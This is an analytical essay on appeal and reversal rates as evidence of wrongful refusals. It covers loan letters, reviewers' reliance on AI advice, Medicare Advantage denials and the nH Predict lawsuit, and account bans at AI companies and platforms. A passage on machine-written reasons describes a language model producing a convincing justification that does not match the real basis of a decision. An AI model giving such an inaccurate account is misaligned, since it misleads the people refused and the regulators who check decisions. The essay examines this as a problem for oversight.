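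Even a reliable appeal rate would be hard to interpret. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly, and sends everyone a vague letter. If 10 percent of both the wrongly and the rightly refused appeal, the lender receives 100 appeals, only five of them from people it wrongly refused. It then switches to letters with figures, which let people see whether it made a mistake. If 40 percent of the wrongly refused and 4 percent of the others now appeal, the lender receives 58 appeals, 20 of them from people it wrongly refused.

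The appeal rate has fallen by almost half, although four times as many wrongly refused people are appealing. A regulator that watched only the appeal rate might conclude that the new letters were discouraging people from appealing. It would learn more from the number of mistakes the lender corrects per 1,000 refusals. The lender also benefits, because its appeal costs fall from $10,000 to $5,800 at the $100 per appeal assumed earlier.

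A clear letter can also help people the lender was right to refuse. Someone earning £1,400 learns that a small pay rise might be enough to qualify. Lenders sometimes worry that applicants who know the threshold will lie about their income, but this is less of a risk for a lender that checks payslips.

### What explanations do to reviewers

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested whether reviewers catch more mistakes when software explains its recommendations. In the study, 240 people judged the prices of used cars with advice from an AI system that used photographs and technical specifications and was right 75 percent of the time. Some participants also read a written explanation of the advice, and some saw the system's separate conclusions from the photographs and from the specifications.

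| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No written explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Written explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Overall advice only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Separate assessments as well | 74.7% | 35.8% |

Explanations made people follow good advice more often, but did not help them notice bad advice. The small fall from 40.0 to 37.7 percent could be due to chance. Participants still made more correct decisions overall, because most of the advice was right.

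That improvement may do nothing for people refused by software. Suppose reviewers responded in the same way to 1,000 refusals, 200 of them wrongful. Without explanations they would correct 80 wrongful refusals, and with explanations about 75. They would also mistakenly reverse about 203 correct refusals instead of 241. The total number of wrong decisions would fall from 361 to 328, but all of the gain would come from letting correct refusals stand. Judging car prices is very different from deciding benefit claims, so only the direction of this result is relevant.

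Showing the separate assessments did the most harm when they agreed. Participants then overrode only 25.0 percent of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5 percent when they saw just the overall advice. The researchers had made the advice right equally often whether or not the two assessments agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust it more. A loan officer could make the same mistake if a credit score and an affordability check both came out badly because both used the same £1,200.

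*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found a similar effect in teams answering questions with AI help. The teams formed their own answers first. When those answers were right, wrong advice misled the teams in only 1.7 percent of cases, but in more than 10 percent when two AI systems gave the same wrong answer. The teams more often went wrong by ignoring good advice. The features of an explanation that made people trust it were not the ones that predicted a correct answer.

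Experience does not solve the problem either. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and people recruited online made decisions about tutoring with suggestions from an AI system. Wrong suggestions misled both groups, whether the system gave only a label or also gave written reasoning or highlighted passages. When the AI was wrong and gave only a label, the tutors were wrong in 66 percent of cases and the online participants in about 76 percent.

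Mishra and colleagues think their explanations failed because they described how the system had reached its advice without giving further evidence about the car. They cite earlier research in which people who could see how a model worked became less likely to notice its large errors, and in which even explanations with no useful content increased trust. But they also cite research in which people relied less on wrong answers when an explanation contradicted itself, and did better when the system showed them how likely it was to be right. Making people think before they could accept the advice also reduced their reliance on wrong answers, though it took more effort.

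An explanation therefore seems most likely to help a reviewer who can check it against something else. A loan officer can check "income recorded as £1,200" against the payslips, but has nothing to look up for "overall profile suggests elevated risk". To catch this mistake, the officer would need one more detail, such as "normal-salary rule not applied".

### Reasons as a way to make people read the file

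The best argument for making reviewers write the reasons themselves is that nobody can justify a decision on a case they have not read. Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, which is too short to write one sentence about the patient. If each of the 300,000 refusals had needed two minutes of writing, the doctors would have spent 10,000 hours on it. A duty to write reasons can therefore set a minimum review time, which the legal tests do not.

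The duty to give reasons may also improve the decision. An officer who has to write that an applicant earns too little may wonder why her income fell and look into it. But an officer who has already decided to refuse can instead search the file for facts that support the refusal. Which happens more often probably depends on whether officers write their reasons before or after they decide.

Having to write reasons also changes which outcome takes the least work, and so which one a rushed reviewer tends to choose. If a loan officer has to write a paragraph for each refusal and nothing for an approval, approving is quicker, as it is for a patent examiner. This protects applicants, though it will also lead the bank to make some loans it should not.

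Organisations found ways around duties to give reasons long before AI. A reviewer can choose a reason from a menu or paste in a standard paragraph. The CFPB aimed its warning about its sample form at lenders that did something similar. But a standard paragraph is at least easy to recognise, because it appears in thousands of letters and contains nothing specific to the person.

### When software writes the reasons

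A language model removes that clue. Given the loan file and the word "refuse", it can write in seconds that the applicant's income has fallen to £1,200, that this leaves little room for repayments, and that the bank has carefully considered her circumstances. The letter would be specific to her even if no one at the bank had read it or the file.

The argument that having to give reasons forces people to read depends on writing being slow, so it fails when the officer only has to approve a draft. If that takes five seconds, the 10,000 hours fall to about 420, and refusing a request is again as easy as granting it.

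The draft may also make the officer's review worse. In the used-car experiment, participants who read fluent explanations of particular cases became no better at noticing wrong advice. An officer who reads a well-written case for refusal before opening the file could easily have the same difficulty. The bank could hide the draft until the officer has made a decision and noted the main reason, but would then lose much of the time it hoped to save.

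Machine-written reasons could be an improvement for applicants. A bank with thousands of refusals a month may not be able to pay staff to explain each one, but software can give every applicant the figures it used and what would have changed the result. If the letter is accurate, the loan applicant can see the £1,200 and send her contract, whether or not a person wrote the letter.

The letter's accuracy depends on how the software produces it. The software can take the reason from the record of the calculation and only put it into plain English, in which case the main risk is a mistake in the wording. Or a language model can receive the file and the outcome and generate a justification, which can be convincing but have nothing to do with the actual decision. If the bank's software had marked the applicant down for her postcode, the model might still write about her income, since a low income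 is the obvious reason to refuse a loan.

Where they apply, both the American and the European rules prohibit such a letter. Regulation B's commentary requires the reasons to describe the factors the lender actually scored, and the Court of Justice requires the principles "actually applied". The applicant cannot detect a breach, but a regulator with access to the software can, by using the Court's suggestion as a test. The regulator changes the recorded income from £1,200 to £1,500, leaves everything else as it was, and runs the calculation again. If the software still refuses the loan, the letter was false. The regulator can repeat the software's decision as often as it likes, which it cannot do with a human reviewer's reasoning, so it could check a random sample of several hundred letters this way.

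## What appeals against health insurers' refusals show

The largest published record of what happens when people challenge refusals comes from American health insurance, mainly Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare benefits under contract with CMS. These insurers report how many prior authorisation requests they receive, how many they refuse and how the appeals end. The figures cover all refusals, whether software, a nurse or a doctor made the decision, and do not separate out automated ones. They still show how much people can learn about wrongful refusals from appeals.

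### Four million refusals and 470,000 appeals

In 2024 the insurers decided 52.8 million requests and refused 4.1 million of them, or 7.7 percent, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients and their doctors appealed against 11.5 percent of the refusals, and 80.7 percent of those appeals succeeded at least in part. That makes about 470,000 appeals, of which 380,000 succeeded. Nobody appealed against the other 3.6 million refusals. (These include partial refusals, such as an insurer approving 10 therapy sessions when the doctor asked for 14.)

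An insurer with a higher refusal rate is not necessarily stricter. In 2024, UnitedHealth Group refused 12.8 percent of requests and Elevance refused 4.2 percent. But Elevance received three requests per member and UnitedHealth received one, so both refused about 13 requests per 100 members. Elevance's rate may be lower because it requires approval for more treatments that it nearly always allows.

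For 2025, insurers in three markets had to publish their rates. KFF collected them from the largest companies.

| Market | Standard requests refused | Appealed refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care (private plans for people on low incomes) | 14% | 47% |
| Marketplace plans sold through the federal website | 18% | 43% |

The Medicare Advantage reversal rates of 80.7 percent for 2024 and 67 percent for 2025 can't be compared directly, because the 2024 figure covers urgent and standard requests to all the insurers, while the 2025 figure covers only standard requests to six large ones, which have 69 percent of the members. These insurers also published percentages without the number of appeals, so KFF had to weight each company's percentage by its membership.

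The weighting alone can make a large difference. Suppose two insurers have the same number of members. One receives 9,000 appeals and reverses 90 percent of the refusals, and the other receives 1,000 and reverses 40 percent. Together they reverse 8,500 of 10,000 appealed refusals, or 85 percent, but the average of their rates weighted by membership is 65 percent. Kaiser Permanente resembles the second insurer. It reversed 40 percent of appealed refusals in 2025, and in 2024 its members made few requests and appealed against only 1.6 percent of refusals.

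### Admissions to nursing facilities

The overall figures also combine very different treatments. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a study by the inspector general of the US health department, covers only hospitals' requests for insurers to pay for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, where patients receive short-term nursing or therapy after an illness, injury or operation. In June 2024, 19 Medicare Advantage organisations refused 12 percent of these requests. Patients and their providers appealed against 18 percent of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95 percent of those.

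Insurers often pay a contractor to handle the requests. The largest contractor, naviHealth, processed half of all the requests in the study. It belongs to UnitedHealth Group but also works for other insurers. It refused 14 percent of the requests it handled, compared with 11 percent for insurers that did the work themselves and 9 percent for other contractors. The insurers reversed 97 percent of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed against.

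naviHealth's refusal rate could be higher partly because more of its requests are for people who already live in a nursing home. Insurers and contractors refused 40 percent of requests for these residents and 11 percent for everyone else. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* reports that some insurers said the residents could return to the nursing home and have therapy there. HHS OIG recommended that CMS look into the differences between insurers and contractors, and CMS neither agreed nor disagreed.

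LeadingAge, which represents providers of care for older people, says appeals took six days on average and 17 percent took ten days or more. Patients usually spend that time in a hospital bed, so the wait does some harm even when the appeal succeeds.

### What a reversal rate can prove

It is tempting to read a 95 percent reversal rate as a 95 percent error rate. To see what it does establish, suppose first that every reversal was right, so that each one corrected a wrongful refusal. Then the share of all refusals that were wrongful is

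*at least a × r, and at most 1 − a × (1 − r)*

where *a* is the appeal rate and *r* the reversal rate. The minimum counts only the refusals that insurers reversed. The maximum counts every refusal except those that insurers upheld on appeal.

In 2024, 11.5 percent of Medicare Advantage refusals were appealed, and 80.7 percent of those appeals succeeded. If every refusal had been appealed, the share overturned would therefore have been between 9.3 percent (0.115 × 0.807) and 97.8 percent. For nursing facilities, the range is 17.1 percent (0.18 × 0.95) to 99.1 percent. The ranges are wide because appeals provide no information about the refusals that nobody appealed.

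| Assumed share of unappealed refusals that were wrongful | Wrongful share of all refusals, all services | Wrongful share of all refusals, nursing facilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% | 17.1% |
| 5% | 13.7% | 21.2% |
| The same as among appealed refusals | 80.7% | 95% |
| All | 97.8% | 99.1% |

Anyone who quotes the reversal rate as an error rate assumes the third row is correct. That is unlikely, because doctors have more reason to appeal when the patient clearly qualifies. The first row is also unlikely, since many patients don't appeal because they are too ill or don't know they can.

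The gap between the minimum and the maximum is always 1 − *a*, the share of refusals that nobody appealed. A higher reversal rate raises both limits but doesn't narrow the gap. Only more appeals or another source of evidence can narrow it.

Comparing reversal rates between treatments can mislead for the same reason. A companion study by the inspector general, summarised in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), found that insurers reversed only 36 percent of appealed refusals for long-term care hospitals and 43 percent for inpatient rehabilitation. Patients appealed against 36 and 31 percent of these refusals respectively, a higher share than for nursing facilities. The minimum share of wrongful refusals is therefore about 13 percent for both, not far below the 17.1 percent for nursing facilities, although the reversal rates alone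 make these refusals look much sounder. Insurers also refused a far larger share of these requests, 65 percent for long-term care hospitals and 54 percent for rehabilitation.

### Reading a sample of the files

A 2022 review by the inspector general's office used a better method. The office drew a random sample of 250 prior authorisation requests that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had refused during one week of June 2019. Experts, including doctors, checked the files against Medicare's coverage rules and found that 13 percent of the requests met them.

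With a simple random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way, which would put the wrongful share between roughly 9 and 17 percent. The 470,000 appeals only place it between 9.3 and 97.8 percent, because they leave out patients who never appealed, whereas the sample of 250 files includes them. The experts also had less reason than an insurer to reach a particular answer, since they had no treatment to pay for and no appeal to settle.

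Combining the two kinds of evidence gives an estimate of how many wrongful refusals went unchallenged. If 13 percent of the 4.1 million refusals in 2024 were also wrongful, there were about 530,000 wrongful refusals. Appeals would have corrected 380,000 of them, assuming again that every reversal was right. The other 150,000 would make up about 4 percent of the 3.6 million refusals that nobody challenged. On these figures, people who were wrongly refused were much more likely than others to appeal, but more than a quarter of them did not.

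This is only an illustration, because the 13 percent comes from 2019 and the rules have changed. Some of the mistakes arose because insurers applied stricter criteria than Medicare's. KFF notes that since the 2024 plan year insurers have had to follow the same criteria as traditional Medicare, which should have reduced such refusals. The 13 percent is also an average, and rates differ between treatments. The minimum of 17.1 percent for nursing facilities is consistent with this average if refusals of that kind are wrong more often than others.

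LeadingAge reports that HHS OIG now plans to examine a sample of case files on care after a hospital stay. The review could show whether the refusals of nursing-facility care were as unjustified as the reversals suggest.

### Why an insurer might reverse a correct refusal

Even the minimums are too high if some reversals did not correct a mistake. Patrick Connole reports in a trade newsletter that AHIP, the insurers' association, criticised the 2026 studies for ignoring a common reason for reversals: the provider sends information missing from the original request. If an insurer's rules require a therapist's report and the hospital forgot to attach it, the insurer followed its rules both when it refused the request and when it approved it once the report arrived. If half of all reversals were like this, the minimum would fall to 4.6 percent for all services and 8.6 percent for nursing facilities.

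Missing documents are probably a large part of the explanation, but insurers bear some responsibility for them. In the 2022 review, some insurers had refused requests for lack of documentation when the records they already had were sufficient. Where a report was missing, a phone call to the hospital could have produced it without a refusal, an appeal and six more days in hospital.

Insurers may also reverse refusals to avoid an independent review. In Medicare Advantage, a refusal that the insurer upholds on appeal goes automatically to an independent reviewer. KFF points out that losing at that review lowers the insurer's star rating, a published measure of quality, so an insurer that expects few appeals may prefer to reverse the refusals that patients do challenge.

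This explanation works best for weak refusals, which the insurer expects the independent reviewer to find wrong. An average stay in a nursing facility cost traditional Medicare $16,000 in 2023. If an insurer thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning before the reviewer, upholding the refusal saves it $11,200 on average, and it should give in only if the paperwork and the risk to its rating would cost more than that. If its chance is 10 percent, the saving is only $1,600. An insurer also has reason to give in on a strong refusal if the patient has already recovered or gone home, because approving a stay that will no longer happen costs nothing.

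Insurers upheld most of the refusals that patients appealed for long-term care hospitals and rehabilitation, even though the same independent review applies. Those stays cost $43,000 and $24,000 on average, more than stays in nursing facilities, where insurers reversed refusals most often. This pattern fits the idea that insurers concede to save money, but it also fits the simpler explanation that nursing-facility patients met the rules more often. Determining which is right would require reading the case files.

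### The claim that nH Predict is wrong 90 percent of the time

The best-known error rate for an automated system in health insurance is based on a reversal rate. In November 2023, patients and their families sued UnitedHealth Group and naviHealth over nH Predict, a program that compares a patient with earlier ones and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing facility. Gene Lokken, whose estate leads the case, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. The insurer covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, as Potter (2026) recounts in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*.

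The plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) describes nH Predict as a model "that Defendants know has a 90% error rate". Healthcare Dive explains that this figure is the share of appealed refusals that were overturned. The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. If 0.2 percent of refusals are appealed, the share of all refusals that were wrongful is at least 0.18 percent (0.002 × 0.9) and at most 99.98 percent. An error rate of 90 percent is therefore possible, but it assumes that the 99.8 percent who did not appeal had cases just as strong as those who did.

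The 0.2 percent is also far below the 18 percent that HHS OIG found for admissions to nursing facilities, so the two probably count different things. UnitedHealth's lawyers asked what the 90 percent was based on. The plaintiffs' answer of September 2025, attached to *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026), lists articles by the news site STAT, three former naviHealth employees, a Senate investigation and conversations with more than 150 people who had similar experiences. The plaintiffs added that they had not yet been able to get evidence from the company. These sources may well show how naviHealth treated patients, but people who contact a lawyer about a refusal are not a random sample.

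naviHealth's 97 percent reversal rate in the inspector general's study looks like confirmation, and LeadingAge blames the company's algorithm for it. But that study covers requests for admission in June 2024. In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company says that its staff stopped using nH Predict for such requests in May 2023. If that is true, the 97 percent says nothing about the program. The company's evidence on the plaintiffs' own cases concerns decisions to stop paying for a stay that had already begun, which the inspector general did not examine.

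UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes any decisions. According to its memorandum, naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, who can approve care but not refuse it. They use the program to prepare for a patient's discharge and to help choose when to review whether the patient still needs the facility. Doubtful cases go to one of about 122 doctors, who decide individually, without relying on the program. In UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, the company also denies the allegation about the 90 percent error rate.

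No court has tested this account. Cigna's PxDx system showed that a doctor's signature does not prove genuine human review. nH Predict could also influence refusals without any doctor seeing its projections. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, cites internal documents in which naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the program's projections, and says that staff who missed the target risked discipline. Coordinators under that pressure would have reason to send a case to a doctor as soon as the projected stay ended.

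The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) notes an October 2024 Senate report which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and the program nH Predict in 2019. This is better evidence of a change than the 90 percent figure. But UnitedHealth adopted both at the same time, so the increase cannot be attributed to the program alone, and a higher refusal rate does not show how many refusals were wrong.

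The lawsuit may never produce an error rate. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining contract dispute is about whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The plaintiffs could win by proving that software made the decisions, even if most of the refusals were correct. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and what it was meant to achieve, but not the program's source code or data. The court postponed ruling on whether the program decides coverage.

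The court has not yet decided whether the plaintiffs can represent other patients. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave them until 31 December 2026 to ask for this and required the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Both dates may have moved, because on 1 September the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let UnitedHealth add a new defence and told both sides to propose later deadlines.

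### Sending refusals to an independent reviewer

In Medicare Advantage, a patient who loses the first appeal doesn't have to start a second one, because the case is automatically referred for outside review. Medicaid managed care and marketplace plans have no such rule. According to KFF, HHS OIG has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers look more carefully at first appeals. That may be why they reverse 67 percent of appealed refusals, compared with 47 percent in Medicaid managed care and 43 percent in marketplace plans. The comparison is weak evidence at best, since the markets cover different patients and treatments. UnitedHealth also reversed 81 percent of appealed refusals in its Medicaid plans, which have no automatic referral.

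The rule's main weakness is that it applies only after somebody appeals. For nursing facilities, patients appealed against 18 percent of refusals and insurers upheld 5 percent of the refusals they appealed, so an independent reviewer would see about nine refusals in every thousand.

CMS could instead require insurers to send every refusal to an independent reviewer. Reviewing the 4.1 million refusals made in 2024 would take about 1,140 full-time reviewers, assuming half an hour per refusal. Starting with nursing-facility admissions would make more sense, since insurers already reverse nearly every such refusal that patients challenge. The review would have to be quick, or everyone would wait longer in hospital. Somebody would also have to ask for missing documents, because an outside doctor with an incomplete file is likely to confirm the refusal.

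Reviewing a random sample would take far fewer staff. If each of the 19 organisations in the 2026 study had to send in 300 randomly chosen refusals a year, fewer than two full-time reviewers could handle the 5,700 files. Samples of that size would be enough to estimate each insurer's share of wrongful refusals to within about four percentage points if the share was near 13 percent. CMS could base part of the star rating on that estimate, so an insurer could no longer protect its rating by giving in to the few patients who appeal and would have to make fewer mistakes. Patients outside the sample would still need the automatic referral.

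### When software writes the appeal

Appealing takes effort, so many people don't do it, but a language model can now draft an appeal in minutes from the refusal letter and the medical records. The figures up to 2024 show no surge in appeals. In Medicare Advantage, the appeal rate rose from 7.5 percent in 2019 to 11.7 percent in 2023 and then stayed about the same.

If such tools do raise the appeal rate, reviewers' workload will quickly increase. At half an hour each, the 470,000 appeals in 2024 would have occupied about 130 full-time reviewers. If patients had appealed against half of all refusals, the insurers would have needed about 570. A team already busy 80 percent of the time can take on only a quarter more work.

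The time a reviewer spends on each appeal could rise or fall. A draft that cites the insurer's criterion, points to the page of the records that shows the patient meets it and attaches the therapist's report would make the reviewer's job easier. A long, fluent draft with details that are not in the records would take more time, because the reviewer would have to check every sentence.

More appeals would also make it more expensive for an insurer to refuse people without review. In the earlier invented example, a review cost $20 and an appeal $100, so automatic refusals were cheaper only if fewer than 20 percent were appealed. If drafting tools raised the appeal rate from 10 to 25 percent, appeals would cost $25 per refusal, and the insurer would save money by having a person check each case first. The insurer could also bring the cost back down by having software read the appeals, but patients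 might then be refused and appeal without any person considering their case.

The reversal rate would probably fall as people with weaker cases began to appeal. If the number of appeals doubled from its 2024 level and 40 percent of the additional ones succeeded, the rate would drop from 80.7 to about 60 percent. The number of patients whose refusals were reversed would rise from 380,000 to about 570,000. A regulator who looked only at the rate might think that insurers had become more accurate, although their original decisions had not changed.

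## Account bans at online platforms and AI companies

A ban by an online platform or AI company usually takes effect at once and stays in place during any appeal. Unlike a refused claimant, a banned user loses something they already had, such as their photos, their customers or work in progress.

Companies have good reasons to ban accounts without waiting for a review. As with Uber's suspended drivers, a real fraudster could do more damage in the meantime, and many banned accounts are fake. There are also too many bans to check beforehand. Anthropic (2026), which makes the AI model Claude, reports 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026. Spending five minutes on each would have kept more than 1,000 full-time reviewers busy for those six months, and if most of the accounts were abusive, the reviewers would mostly have confirmed correct bans.

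Giving full reasons is also riskier here than in a loan refusal. A spammer who learns that software bans accounts for sending 200 identical messages an hour will stay just below that limit. A platform can reduce this risk by telling the user which post broke which rule without revealing how it detected the violation. EU law requires platforms to give reasons, but Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Metas Willkür unterworfen* that Meta closes Facebook and Instagram accounts without clearly explaining why. In October 2026 Meta apologised for suspending the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement against President Trump.

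### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic has published worldwide figures for four half-years. The last two columns of the table follow from its rounded counts.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeal rate | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
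| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

The reversal rate stayed between about 3 and 4 percent until the end of 2025 and then tripled. At the old rate of 3.3 percent, the company would have reversed about 13,000 bans in early 2026 instead of 42,000.

Anthropic published the figures without explaining the rise. A new detection method may have caught more legitimate users, or reviewers may have become more careful or more lenient. A change in what counts as a ban is a less likely cause. In its reports for the first two periods, Anthropic mentioned only breaches of its usage policy (Anthropic, 2025; Anthropic, 2025). In the report for late 2025, it added breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported countries (Anthropic, 2026). The description for early 2026 is the same, so the wider definition cannot account for the latest jump.

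By the bounds used earlier for insurers, between 0.4 and 97 percent of the bans in early 2026 were wrongful.

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) explains in general terms how the company detects violations. Specially instructed or trained versions of Claude, called classifiers, monitor conversations for particular kinds of harm, and other software compares uploaded images with databases of known child abuse material. But the worldwide figures do not separate bans that software issued alone from bans that a person decided on.

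They also leave out how many people review appeals and how long users wait. On its help page, Anthropic tells banned users that its safeguards team can investigate further. The company warns that replies are taking longer than normal because of a recent launch, and gives no deadline.

At five minutes per appeal, the 52,000 appeals in late 2025 would have needed about five full-time reviewers, and the 398,000 in early 2026 would have needed about 37. Five reviewers could have spent about 40 seconds on each of the early 2026 appeals.

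### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes less about bans worldwide. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives global totals for government data requests and child safety reports, but none for bans or appeals.

OpenAI describes its process in more detail in its EU report on 2024. It says that software tracks each account's violations and sends warnings, and that repeated misuse can lead to the account's closure. Human agents typically review the individual violations, and a human agent reviews appeals. The report gives no error rate for account closures. OpenAI's general policy, *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), says only this about appeals: the company "may reassess" a decision.

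OpenAI publishes its EU figures for 2025 in separate spreadsheets. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts warnings as suspensions of the service, so someone who received a warning and kept using ChatGPT could appear in the same category as someone who was locked out.

More information should follow, as the EU has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the stricter rules for such services, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. Google already reports on its largest services twice a year, for example in its *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025). The EU's standard reports must include the number of complaints and their outcomes, the share of automated decisions, measures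 of accuracy and the number of moderators, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*.

### What a 3 percent reversal rate could mean

A reversal rate near 3 percent, like Anthropic's until 2025, could come from accurate bans, poor review or many hopeless appeals. In each of the invented cases below, a company receives 50,000 appeals and reverses 1,500 bans.

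| Situation | Wrongly banned people who appeal | Share of them the reviewers reinstate | Appeals from spammers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate bans, careful review | 1,500 | 100% | Few |
| Inaccurate bans, token review | 15,000 | 10% | Few |
| Careful review, many hopeless appeals | 1,500 | 100% | 40,000 |

With token review, 13,500 of the 48,500 appeal rejections would be mistakes. A second review of 100 randomly chosen rejections, like the one suggested earlier for loan files, would find about 28 mistakes if the first reviews were token, and none if they were careful.

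In the last case, the overall reversal rate was 3 percent, but reviewers reversed 1,500 of the 10,000 bans appealed by ordinary users, or 15 percent. The spammers' 40,000 appeals lowered the overall rate. The company could show this difference by publishing reversal rates separately for each reason for a ban, and for new and long-standing accounts.

Neither check covers people who never appealed, so the company would also need to audit a random sample of unchallenged bans. This is harder than auditing refused insurance claims, because a fake account can look genuine and its owner may not answer questions. But an auditor can check whether the conversation or post that led to the ban broke the rules.

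*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), by the Meta researchers Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, proposes a cheaper check that works regardless of who appeals. It compares reversals with an error limit that the platform declared in advance. If a platform promises that at most 3 percent of its removals will be wrong, and then reverses 47,000 out of a million, it has missed its target even if few people appealed. That conclusion would hold unless more than 36 percent of the reversed removals had been correct and the platform restored the posts for some other reason, such as goodwill.

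If Anthropic had promised that at most one ban in 1,000 would be wrongful, it could have made 11,400 mistakes in early 2026 without breaking the promise. It reversed 42,000 bans, so it would have broken the promise unless at least 73 percent of those reversals were for reasons other than correcting a mistake. This calculation assumes that the reversed bans were issued in the same period, which the published figures don't establish.

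The test is informative only when a platform exceeds its limit, since a platform can stay below it simply because few people appeal. The test also needs a limit, and Agarwal and colleagues point out that the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) does not require platforms to declare one. Their paper is theoretical and includes no results from real platforms.

### Why European platforms reverse more decisions

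The DSA gives users in the EU the right to challenge decisions about their posts and accounts. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), in two years users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30 percent of them.

That is about nine times Anthropic's rate in late 2025, but the European figure also covers removed posts and posts that a platform made less visible. Someone who appeals over a single post is often an ordinary user, and a reviewer can compare the post with one rule. The Commission gives no separate reversal rate for accounts.

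The high rate doesn't prove that platforms handle complaints well either. KPMG compared the audits that the DSA requires and found that internal complaint handling was among the duties on which auditors gave the most negative opinions.

Platforms also have to report each decision to a public database. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined 630 million records from eight platforms for the second half of 2025. Facebook and Instagram labelled roughly 180 million of their records "account". But the database does not clearly distinguish actions against accounts from actions against their posts, so this figure is not a count of bans.

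Platforms' accuracy figures can mislead too. Facebook reported an accuracy that rounded to 100 percent and a precision of 96 percent. Precision is the share of the software's removals that were correct, while accuracy is the share of all its decisions that were correct, including decisions to leave a post up. Suppose software checks 20 million posts, removes 1,000, 40 of them wrongly, and misses 886 that break the rules. Its accuracy is 99.995 percent, although one in 25 of its removals was a mistake.

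Facebook reported taking 172 million actions on its own initiative under its terms in that half-year. If 4 percent were wrong, that would be about 7 million mistakes. This estimate is rough because the precision figure describes automated moderation, and people took part in some of the actions.

Trujillo and colleagues also found that the platforms' reports contradicted the database. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their database records as fully automated. YouTube reported about 30 million actions against users' content on its own initiative, but the database contained only 170,000. Anyone who uses the database to measure how often software decides alone could therefore be badly misled.

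### When a platform sends no evidence

Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body certified under the DSA. Platforms pay for this, and it is free for users. Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, asks the platform for the material behind its decision. For a banned account, that material is the last post that supposedly broke the rules. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may issue a "default decision" in the user's favour without reviewing the case.

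Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* covers 10,285 decisions. In 7,378 of them, the Centre ruled for the user by default because the platform sent no evidence. It reviewed the other 2,907 and disagreed with the platform in 1,714, or 59 percent. Users won 88 percent of all cases, mostly by default.

Even the 59 percent is a poor measure of wrongful refusals, because most of the reviewed cases concerned reported posts that a platform had left online. The Centre overturned 52 percent of the removal decisions it reviewed.

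The lack of evidence was worst for account suspensions. The Centre received more than 5,000 disputes within its remit, but could fully assess fewer than 150. It overturned the platform's decision in 35 percent of those. The rate for all suspensions could be higher or lower, because platforms may have sent evidence mainly where they had a strong case.

Platforms sometimes said they could not find the post, sent only the user's profile text, or argued that bans for repeated violations fell outside Appeals Centre Europe's powers. Thomas Hughes, who runs the Centre, told Courthouse News that platforms often cite "operational limitations" (*Big Tech’s moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe’s appeals system*). In October 2025, Black Belt News Network reported that YouTube had said the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share user data. YouTube and the Centre have since agreed on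 how to share it. But in the year to September 2026, Google sent only two of the more than 850 items the Centre requested, according to the Centre's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026).

Some requests may also be hard to answer because most of the disputed suspensions were for breaking rules about accounts themselves, and a ban for running a fake account may not depend on any single post. The platform could still explain what made the account look fake, though it would have the same worry about helping evaders.

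### Whether platforms follow the decisions

With a default decision, the user wins if the platform does nothing, which is the opposite of a default refusal. It also saves the Centre from reviewing a case without evidence. But platforms only have to engage with the process in good faith and do not have to follow the decision, so a banned user can win and remain banned. The Centre says it hears from frustrated users every week.

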